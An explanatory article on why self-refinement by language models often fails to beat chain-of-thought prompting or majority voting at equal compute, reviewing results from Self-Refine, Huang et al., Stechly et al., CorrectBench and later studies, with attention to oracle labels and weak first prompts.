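# Why Self-Refinement Can Score Below Chain-of-Thought Prompting Despite Using More Compute

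## What self-refinement and chain-of-thought prompting do

In self-refinement, a language model answers a question, criticises its answer and rewrites it, once or several times. On many reasoning tasks the rewritten answer is no more accurate than the one the same model gives with chain-of-thought prompting, where it writes out its steps once. On some tasks it is less accurate, even though self-refinement generates several times as much text. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested both methods with three small open models on two sets of maths problems. The methods had identical accuracy in five of the six pairings of model and problem set, and in the sixth self-refinement scored 58.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 61.3%.

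Self-refinement can score below chain-of-thought prompting despite using more compute. This seems odd because more compute usually makes a language model more accurate, and people usually improve their work by reviewing it.

### Tokens, calls and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole short words and sometimes parts of longer ones. To write each token, it takes all the text so far as input, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it. A model call is one exchange in which a program sends a prompt and the model returns a finished reply. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a prompt for improving an earlier answer has to include that answer.

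The sampling temperature, T, controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the probability of picking that token is proportional to exp(z_i / T). As T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and the same prompt gives the same reply every time; this is called greedy decoding. At T = 0.7, a common setting, the model sometimes picks less likely tokens, so two runs on the same question can follow different reasoning and reach different answers.

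Each generated token requires another pass through the network, so the number of generated tokens is a fairly good measure of compute. Mirzaei counts every token that a method generates for a question, including critiques that users don't see. Clock time would be a worse measure because it depends on the hardware and on how many requests run at the same time.

A count of generated tokens omits the tokens a model reads, and refinement makes the model reread its own draft. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) accounts for this reading with a fixed window of tokens that has to hold the question, the draft and a small overhead, leaving only the remainder for reasoning. If the window is 2,000 tokens, the question 100 and the draft 300, a refining model has 1,600 tokens left for reasoning, ignoring overhead, while a fresh attempt has 1,900. Counting only generated tokens therefore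 favors self-refinement. It would look worse if the measure included reading, and worse again if it included waiting time, because its calls have to run one after another while independent attempts can run at the same time.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate reasoning steps before its final answer, in one pass. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a solved example that showed only the result, the model answered 27. When the example also showed its steps (Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. According to *A Survey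 of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough, even without solved examples.

At least in the models of 2022, extra tokens helped when they carried steps that the answer could build on, but more tokens alone did not guarantee higher accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation was enough by having the model print a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation that the problem called for. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps, as it was when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may include checking and backtracking, so a reasoning model can do some revising within a single pass.

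Self-consistency, or majority voting, is a simple way to use more tokens. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample several chains of thought independently at a temperature above zero and return the most common final answer. In their example, a woman sells her leftover eggs at $2 each. Two of three sampled chains end at $18 and the third makes a mistake, so the vote returns $18. Sampling 40 chains per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

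Voting doesn't require anyone to recognise a good solution. The right answer only has to be the most common one, which can happen even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are so varied that none gets as many votes as the right one. If one particular mistake is more likely than the correct answer, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win. Nguyen and colleagues include this condition in their formula for group accuracy.

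### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of self-refinement. One model performs every step without further training, using three different prompts that each contain a few worked examples.

1. **First answer.** The model receives the task prompt and the question, and writes an answer.
2. **Feedback.** The same model receives the feedback prompt, the question and its latest answer, and writes a critique. The worked examples steer it towards feedback that names a concrete change and points at the passage to change.
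3. **Stopping rule.** The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or when the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds.
4. **Rewrite.** The model receives the rewrite prompt, the question and the whole history of answers and critiques, and writes a new answer. The loop then goes back to step 2.

"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" gives an example in which the model first writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model then criticizes the program as slow, proposes the formula N(N + 1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it. The final output is normally the last rewrite. For a few tasks, such as inventing acronyms, it is the version the model itself scored highest.

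Three full rounds take seven calls:

| Call | What the prompt holds besides its instructions | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | answer 0 |
| 2 | question, answer 0 | critique 0 |
| 3 | question, answer 0, critique 0 | answer 1 |
| 4 | question, answer 1 | critique 1 |
| 5 | question, answers 0–1, critiques 0–1 | answer 2 |
| 6 | question, answer 2 | critique 2 |
| 7 | question, answers 0–2, critiques 0–2 | answer 3 |

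Over these calls the model generates four answers and three critiques, but its input includes nine answers and six critiques, counting repeats, because every rewrite prompt contains the full history. In Mirzaei's runs, three rounds generated between 4.7 and 6.1 times as many tokens as one chain of thought. The multiple is below seven, the number of calls, presumably because critiques are shorter than solutions. Mirzaei's prompts are also simpler than the originals. The model receives one prompt to point out any errors, specifically and briefly, then another containing the critique and a request for an improved solution. Neither prompt mentions the option of leaving a correct answer unchanged.

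Much of the later argument depends on where the information in the critique comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic self-correction" to mean revision that draws only on the model's own abilities. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as test results, search results or a human comment. An oracle label is the known correct answer, which an experimenter can use to decide which answers to revise or when to stop.

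Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described a variant that retries only when an evaluator judges the answer wrong. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, stores it in a memory that usually holds one to three reflections, and does the task again with them in its prompt. This continues until an attempt passes or the tries run out. Reflexion starts over each time instead of editing a draft as Self-Refine does. *ThinkTwice* (2026), a paper on training models to refine, notes that starting over can discard useful local corrections.

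Reflexion is a form of gating in which the model revises an answer only when an evaluator signals that it is wrong, so the method depends heavily on the evaluator. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues used an oracle label, checking each attempt against the known answer. Mirzaei's version had the model judge itself, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accepted its first answer on every question. It never retried, so its Reflexion runs consisted of one chain of thought followed by a short verdict.

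### Why it should work, and the first results

Self-refinement is based on the intuition that spotting an error should be easier than avoiding it. A model commits to each step of a solution before writing the next, but when it reviews the solution, it has all the steps in its prompt. Madaan and colleagues compare this with a person who types "Send me the data ASAP", notices that it sounds rude and softens it.

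Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is far quicker than finding the factors. Checking the answer to a word problem saves less work, because the reviewer more or less has to solve the problem again. In self-refinement, that reviewer is the same model that may have made the mistake.

The original results fit that distinction rather well. The scores below are percentages from before and after refinement, but what they measure varies by task.

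| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 8.8 → 30.4 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue response | 36.4 → 63.6 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Code optimisation | 14.8 → 23.0 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Code readability | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Acronym generation | 41.6 → 56.4 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Sentences with required words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 64.1 → 64.1 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

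The dialogue figures are the percentages of head-to-head comparisons in which a language model preferred each reply, so each pair adds up to 100. Human judges, who could also declare a tie, preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 54% of cases and its first reply in 16%. Refinement still came out ahead, but these figures measure only how much readers like a reply. Code optimisation has a more objective measure, the percentage of programs the model sped up, and refinement raised GPT-4's score on it by 8.7 points.

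GPT-4's 0.2-point gain on maths is about three of the 1,319 questions. Madaan and colleagues attribute the flat result to the difficulty of detecting errors, because a wrong chain of reasoning can look consistent enough to pass for a correct one. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the maths problems, even though the worked examples in the feedback prompt start from the premise that the solution contains an error. When an oracle label restricted rewriting to wrong answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 68.9%. Madaan and colleagues also examined by hand 35 failed refinements from maths and code optimisation. The feedback had put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In only 6%, the model had received good feedback but made a mistake in the rewrite.

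Those models are now old, but newer ones have not clearly done better. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested one round of Self-Refine on puzzles, chess and contest maths. The average change in score ranged from a 2-point gain for GPT-4o to an 8-point loss for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

One way to judge self-refinement is by whether revision improves on the model's own first answer. That depends on the repair rate c, the share of initially wrong answers that revision corrects, and the damage rate d, the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If a model first gets 80 of 100 questions right, with c = 20% and d = 5%, revision corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, so the score stays at 80. An unchanged score can therefore mean either that the model changed nothing or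 that its repairs and errors cancelled out.

Another question is whether the whole loop beats a single chain of thought. When the first answer is itself a chain of thought, as in Mirzaei's runs, this is the same as asking whether revision beats the first answer. The two questions differed in the original maths experiment, where the model's first answer was a short Python program. A loop that starts from an answer given without reasoning could improve on it a great deal and still score below one chain of thought.

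Temperature can also change which method scores higher. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Mirzaei's 3-billion-parameter model scores 58.7% with Self-Refine, 61.3% with one greedy chain, and an average of 55.7% with chains sampled at temperature 0.7.

The most demanding test is whether refinement beats using the same compute for more attempts. In this equal-compute comparison, each method may use the same number of tokens or calls, and refinement is usually compared with self-consistency, which takes a vote over fresh attempts. The result can differ sharply from a comparison with a single chain. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, three rounds of refinement scored 66.7%, the same as one chain, while self-consistency with as much compute as the refinement scored 73.0%.

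Madaan and colleagues tested whether simply generating more outputs would do as well as refinement. They compared one refined output from ChatGPT with four unrefined ones, and human judges still preferred the refined output to all four. But the test did not give both methods the same number of tokens, and it measured preference, so it doesn't show how voting would have done on questions with a right answer. Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, so it can't find a majority among four different replies in a conversation. The practical alternative there is a weaker method, such as picking one attempt arbitrarily, and Mirzaei grants that self-criticism may well beat that.

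## Accuracy before and after self-correction

The simplest test of self-refinement is to score a model's first answers, have the model revise them without outside help, and score the revised answers. The difference between the two scores is the net effect of revision. It doesn't show why answers changed or whether revision was a good use of the extra compute.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Huang and colleagues ran the test that later studies start from. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same question sets, but those experiments used oracle labels to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues removed the labels, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. The procedure had three steps:

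1. The model answers the question.
2. It receives the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" and writes a critique.
3. It receives the instruction "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer" and answers again.

One round therefore takes three calls, and a second round brings the total to five.

Besides GSM8K, Huang and colleagues tested the models on CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. They used 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, which test everyday knowledge and have five options each. They also used 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and the models had to answer these from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question in all three sets. To save money, the researchers gave the other models random samples of 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 1, while GPT-4-Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter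 chat version of Meta's Llama 2 ran at 0.

For GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, the first column of scores below is in effect the accuracy of chain-of-thought prompting. Huang and colleagues call the first answer "standard prompting", but the prompts in their appendix for both sets include the instruction "Explain your reasoning", and the printed replies contain step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Question set | First answer (1 call) | One round (3 calls) | Two rounds (5 calls) |
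|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
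| Llama 2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score was lower after two rounds than at the start, but some of the drops are too small to mean much on their own. GPT-4-Turbo lost a net three questions out of 200 on GSM8K and two on CommonSenseQA. GPT-3.5 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues reported that an earlier GPT-3.5 release's GSM8K score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.91 points.

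GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance. Its correct answers fell from 191 out of 200 to 178, a net loss of 13. Only 9 of its first answers were wrong, so revision could have corrected at most 9, in which case it also made 22 correct answers wrong. If each of those 31 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. With fewer corrections, the split would be even more uneven. The drops for Llama 2 on both datasets and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 had about 460 fewer correct answers on CommonSenseQA after one round.

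GPT-3.5 ended with its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. It changed about 330 answers, but the net loss was only about 16 correct answers. Two of the printed examples show how similar a correction and a new error can look. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice, but it caught this mistake on review. In the other, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. On review, it correctly calculated a daily cost of $2.50 but multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and gave $37.50.

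On CommonSenseQA, the model often abandoned a sensible choice after reviewing it. When asked what would result from thrusting a sharp sword towards a person, GPT-3.5 first chose "puncture wound". It then reasoned that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition". Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often seem relevant to the question, so a request to look for problems can push a model towards one of them.

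The result also depends on which release of a model is tested. Huang and colleagues chose the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5 because the March release almost always labeled its first answer correct. A model that does this rarely revises its answers, so its score barely changes.

### Other wordings of the feedback prompt

Asking a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so a more neutral instruction might lower accuracy less. Huang and colleagues tested three such instructions on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. The scores for those models in the table above come from one of the three. Each cell below gives the accuracy after one round and then after two.

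| Feedback instruction | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K (first answer 91.5) | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA (84.0) | Llama 2, GSM8K (62.0) | Llama 2, CommonSenseQA (64.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the answer could be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0, 90.0 | 81.5, 83.0 | 43.5, 36.5 | 37.5, 36.5 |
| Determine whether the answer is correct, and if not, find the problems | 90.0, 90.0 | 74.5, 81.0 | 46.5, 30.5 | 26.0, 37.0 |
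| Verify whether the answer is correct, and explain | 91.0, 91.0 | 81.5, 83.5 | 58.0, 41.5 | 24.0, 43.0 |

All 24 scores after self-correction are below the accuracy of the first answers, but the prompt's wording still matters a good deal. With the instruction to verify and explain, GPT-4-Turbo ended one question short of its original score on each set. The same instruction lowered Llama 2's GSM8K score by only 4 points after one round, but by 20.5 after two, and Llama 2's one-round score on CommonSenseQA was the lowest in the table. After two rounds, this wording scored highest of the three for both models on both sets. A good prompt can therefore make revision nearly harmless for a strong model, but even the best wording here left Llama 2 more than 20 points below its first answers after two rounds.

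Someone could presumably find a self-correction prompt that raises the score on a particular question set. Huang and colleagues accept this but argue that such a search would no longer test unaided self-correction, because it would use scored examples to choose the prompt. The same search could also improve the first prompt, and that improvement wouldn't require extra model calls.

### Puzzles and planning problems

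Popular question sets have some weaknesses as tests of self-correction. A model may have seen the questions in training. On a multiple-choice question, a model that never repeats a rejected answer will reach the right one sooner or later, even if it learns nothing from the criticism. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, therefore gave GPT-4 problems that have many possible answers and that a program can check:

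- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph colouring.** Give each point in a network one of a fixed number of colours, so that no two connected points share a colour.
- **Blocksworld.** List the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- **Mystery Blocksworld.** Solve the same kind of planning problem with the familiar names replaced by unrelated words, so that one of the actions is "succumb".

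GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. In the self-critique condition, it proposed an answer, then judged and criticised that answer in a separate call. The loop ended if GPT-4 judged the answer correct. Otherwise, it received the full history of answers and critiques and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. Stechly and colleagues also ran self-consistency with 15 answers per problem, and a version of the loop in which a program checked each answer and returned only whether the answer was correct.

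| Problem | Single query | Self-critique | Vote over 15 answers | Loop with a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 10% |

Accuracy falls sharply in graph colouring and rises by just as much in Blocksworld. In the other two rows, GPT-4 initially solved so few problems that self-critique could not lower its accuracy much, and a drop of two puzzles in the Game of 24 is weak evidence of any effect.

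Stechly and colleagues trace the difference to how often GPT-4 rejected correct answers. It rejected 113 of the 118 colourings and 100 of the 103 Mystery Blocksworld plans that the program marked correct. A correct first answer therefore rarely ended the loop. GPT-4 kept replacing answers until it ran out of rounds, so it finished with a later and usually worse one. On ordinary Blocksworld, where the loop helped, it rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans.

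Blocksworld is an exception to the pattern of falling scores. When GPT-4 criticised its own plans without outside help, accuracy rose by 15 points and was 13 points higher than with a vote over 15 answers. It is less clear that this self-correction loop would have beaten a good chain-of-thought prompt. Stechly and colleagues describe the single query as standard prompting, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4 writing out its reasoning for the first time when it criticised its plan. The loop could also make up to 30 calls, twice as many as the vote.

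When a program checked the answers instead of GPT-4, the same loop improved on the single query for all four kinds of problem. Since the rest of the loop stayed the same, GPT-4's judgement of its own answers is the most likely cause of the losses. The critiques mattered little. When Stechly and colleagues just repeated the original question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer, GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 40% of the colourings, 68% of the Blocksworld problems and 9% of the Mystery Blocksworld ones.

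### CorrectBench

Later tests give a more mixed picture. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that covers eleven correction methods. Four of the methods use outside tools, three involve extra training, and four rely on the model's own judgement:

- **RCI** (recursive criticism and improvement) is the three-step procedure that Huang and colleagues used, with the same instruction to find problems.
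- **CoVe** (chain of verification) has the model write questions that check its draft, answer them separately and then revise the draft.
- **Self-Refine** is the loop of feedback and rewriting.
- **Reflexion** normally has access to a search tool, but this version runs without one.

The main results cover nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Tie and colleagues drew about 100 questions from each of seven sets. The sets not already described are GPQA (difficult science questions), AQUA and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The scores below are percentages, averaged over the nine models.

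| Question set | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine | Reflexion, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 83.3 | 79.7 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 69.5 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 81.1 | 63.9 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 92.0 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
| AQUA | 61.2 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
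| MATH | 75.1 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 79.3 | 81.8 | 65.0 |
| HumanEval | 72.7 | 60.1 | 67.5 | 77.0 | – | – |

On these figures, Self-Refine beats chain-of-thought prompting on five of the six datasets where both have a score, and is only 0.2 points behind on the sixth, GSM8K. It is also ahead in about five out of six pairings of one model with one dataset. The main exception is Llama 3.1 8B, whose Self-Refine score is 10.6 points below its chain-of-thought score on HotpotQA and 9.9 points below on CommonSenseQA. Tie and colleagues conclude that models can correct themselves, especially on harder problems.

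That conclusion needs some caution because Self-Refine didn't revise the answers scored in the other columns. It started from a prompt with nine worked examples that solve word problems with short Python programs, while the chain-of-thought prompt was an instruction to think step by step, without examples. The gap between the two columns therefore reflects both the revision and the very different first prompts.

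Some of the scores are also hard to believe. GPQA accounts for half of Self-Refine's total lead over chain-of-thought prompting. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet chain-of-thought prompting averaged 16.5%. A score that far below guessing suggests a problem with how the answers were formatted or marked. GPT-3.5 scored 97.4% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 75.9% on the full set.

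The sample runs in the appendix of Tie and colleagues' paper add to the doubt. In one, a model correctly finds that the solutions of x² − 5x + 5 = 9 add up to 5, but gets no credit because the answer key has 3. In the Self-Refine run, the program being revised adds up cars in a car park, although the question is about the degree of a polynomial.

RCI is a better comparison because it starts from the same step-by-step instruction as chain-of-thought prompting, then adds criticism and revision. It scored lower than chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K (by 5.0 points), HotpotQA (3.6) and CommonSenseQA (1.7), but higher on the other four sets, by 2.3 to 7.4 points. Across all seven sets, RCI averages 67.5%, chain-of-thought prompting 66.1% and the direct prompt 67.8%. The losses are on the same three sets that Huang and colleagues used, but the gains on the others offset them, so this kind of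 revision had little effect overall.

Reflexion without tools scored 10 to 19 points below the direct prompt on every set except GPQA. Its prompts are for an agent that can search Wikipedia, and Tie and colleagues think that weaker models get stuck when the tools are missing. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of self-criticism in general.

Tie and colleagues also measured running time on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Correction methods generally took longer than the direct prompt or chain-of-thought prompting, and DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, took notably longer than the other two. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting remains competitive because it gives reasonable accuracy in much less time. The argument for it is mostly its speed, since in their results it scored below the direct prompt on five of the seven sets.

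They counted tokens as well, on 150 MATH problems, though not for Self-Refine:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Model calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Chain of thought | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5% |
| RCI | 1,780 | 1.2 | 70.2% |
| CoVe | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0% |
| Reflexion, no tools | 1,460 | 3.5 | 72.8% |

CoVe gains 5.5 points over chain-of-thought prompting with about 12% more tokens, but the call counts don't match the methods. RCI is listed at an average of 1.2 calls and CoVe at 1.0, yet a round of RCI takes three calls, and CoVe uses separate prompts for the draft, the checking questions, their answers and the final version. Unless this mismatch can be explained, the token counts are weak evidence of how much compute each method uses.

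### Self-Refine on six models from 2024 and 2025

Wan and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they scored each model's answers before and after one round of Self-Refine. Accuracy on individual tasks changed much more than the averages did. They also tested two open models, one of which, Llama 3.3 70B, gained more than GPT-4o.

| Model | Game of 24 | Word sorting | Checkmate in one | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
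|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8 → 25.5 | 55.0 → 58.8 | 30.7 → 10.7 | 20.0 → 13.3 | 6.7 → 16.7 | 30 → 25 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 → 33.7 | 86.3 → 78.8 | 41.3 → 38.7 | 13.3 → 20.0 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 34 → 36 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 → 86.7 | 90.0 → 87.5 | 34.7 → 20.0 | 80.0 → 83.3 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 73 → 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7 → 52.0 | 97.5 → 88.8 | 17.3 → 16.0 | 80.0 → 76.7 | 63.3 → 70.0 | 69 → 61 |
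| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 → 6.1 | 13.8 → 23.8 | 2.7 → 1.3 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 10.0 → 3.3 | 11 → 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 → 33.7 | 75.0 → 76.3 | 8.0 → 5.3 | 33.3 → 40.0 | 3.3 → 6.7 | 28 → 32 |

After self-correction, 11 of the 30 scores were higher, 15 were lower and 4 were the same. The two AIME columns, which come from a high-school maths competition, are weak evidence because each has only 30 questions. One question is worth 3.3 points, and no model gained or lost more than three questions in either column.

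The other columns show some large changes in both directions. All six models got worse at finding a checkmate in one move, some only by tiny amounts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gained 14 to 16 points on the Game of 24, and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 10 points on sorting words alphabetically. DeepSeek-R1 lost 33 points on the Game of 24. Even an unchanged score can involve a lot of revision, since o3-mini changed 11% of its Game of 24 answers from wrong to right and another 11% from right to wrong.

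Wan and colleagues also report a second round of self-correction for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, which raised accuracy for some and lowered it for others. GPT-4o's average rose again, to 38%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell to 54%. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 52.0% after the first round to 35.7% after the second, less than half its score before any correction. GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini each recovered 2 points but stayed below their original scores.

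Both reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost accuracy on average. With only two such models, it's hard to tell whether this holds for reasoning models in general. Wan and colleagues started their experiments before GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out, so the results aren't direct evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Unlike the prompts Huang and colleagues used, the first prompts for these tasks also do not include an instruction to reason step by step. That may not matter much for the competition problems, since GPT-4o-mini's printed first answer to one of them is a long worked solution anyway. It could matter for the Game of 24, where GPT-4o first solved only 17% of the puzzles, less than half as many as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o may often have answered without working anything out. If so, part of its 16-point gain came from reasoning that a better first prompt would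 have produced in one call.

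## Reported gains and losses that do not come from reasoning

A model's score can change between its first and revised responses even if its reasoning gets no better or worse. The experimenter may use the answer key to decide which responses to revise, give the model fuller instructions for the revision than for the first attempt, or let it reason only when it revises. All of these make revision look better than it is. The grading program may also fail to find the final answer in some responses, which can make revision look better or worse.

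### Known answers as a stopping rule

Before testing self-correction without oracle labels, Huang and colleagues ran it as the earlier papers had, using the labels to stop revision as soon as an answer was correct. They found similarly large gains with up to two rounds of revision. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Model | Question set | First answer | With oracle labels | Wrong answers repaired |
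|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 4% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 19% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 20% |

When labels are used to prevent the model from revising correct answers, the damage rate is zero and the score cannot fall. On GSM8K, GPT-4 corrected 4 of its 9 wrong answers and kept all 191 right ones. Without the labels, the same procedure reduced its correct answers by a net 13.

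Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses to show how little such a gain can mean. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so four remain when the label rules out the first choice. Two different guesses then find the right option half the time, and four always find it. Correcting half of GPT-3.5's errors with two guesses raises accuracy by 12.1 points, from 75.8% to 87.9%, just short of the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its own revisions. Starting from GPT-4's first answers, two guesses raise accuracy to 91.0%, while GPT-4's own revisions reach only 85.5%.

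The guesser does have the advantage of never repeating a rejected option. GPT-4 probably kept many of its wrong choices, since it repaired only 7 out of 36. Guessing also wouldn't work on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. GPT-3.5's gain there suggests that it can fix about a third of its errors when something else finds them. Fixing them may not require useful criticism, though. In the puzzle experiments by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 also gained when it only retried the original question until a program accepted its answer.

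In practice, a signal as good as an oracle label is sometimes available. A programmer can run unit tests, which check code against known cases, without knowing what the correct code looks like. But someone who already has the answer to a maths problem has little reason to ask the model for it.

### A first prompt that leaves out part of the task

In CommonGen-Hard, one of the original Self-Refine tasks, the model has to write coherent text that uses all of 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score is the percentage that appear. The original prompt for the first answer didn't make clear that every concept had to appear. The feedback prompt had the model look for missing concepts, so the model got the full task only after it had written its first answer.

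Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, then added one instruction to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts".

| First prompt | First answer (1 call) | After self-correction (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as first reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

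The added instruction raised the first answer's score by 28.8 points without any extra calls. With the original prompt, six extra calls raised the score by only 8.1 points. When the first prompt described the whole task, self-correction lowered the score by 6.7 points.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report similar problems with the first prompts of two other Self-Refine tasks. In the dialogue task, the first prompt described the desired reply as "not interesting" and "not very engaging", but the feedback prompt then had the model score replies on how interesting and engaging they were. In the sentiment task, the model had to turn a positive review into a very negative one. Some worked examples in the first prompt showed much milder changes, such as from "very positive" to "positive", while the examples in the refinement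 prompt all ended in a very negative review.

Madaan and colleagues reported GPT-4's largest gains on these three tasks. Huang and colleagues re-tested only CommonGen-Hard, so it's unclear how much of the other two gains would remain with a better first prompt. Maths word problems, where the original gain was close to zero, are less prone to this flaw because the question already states the task.

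Kamoi and colleagues propose that a fair test should start from the "best-possible initial responses", meaning that the first attempt should get, as far as possible, the same instructions, tools and information as the revision. A weaker first answer is acceptable if the aim is only to find out whether the final output beats other methods, but those methods must then include strong ones such as self-consistency.

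Most of the prominent early successes fail this standard. The survey covers papers up to May 2024 and lists five representative studies that reported success with prompting alone. Two, RCI and Reflexion, used known answers. Two more, Self-Refine and the revision step of Constitutional AI, had weak first prompts. The first prompt in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for making replies less harmful, didn't include an instruction to avoid harm.

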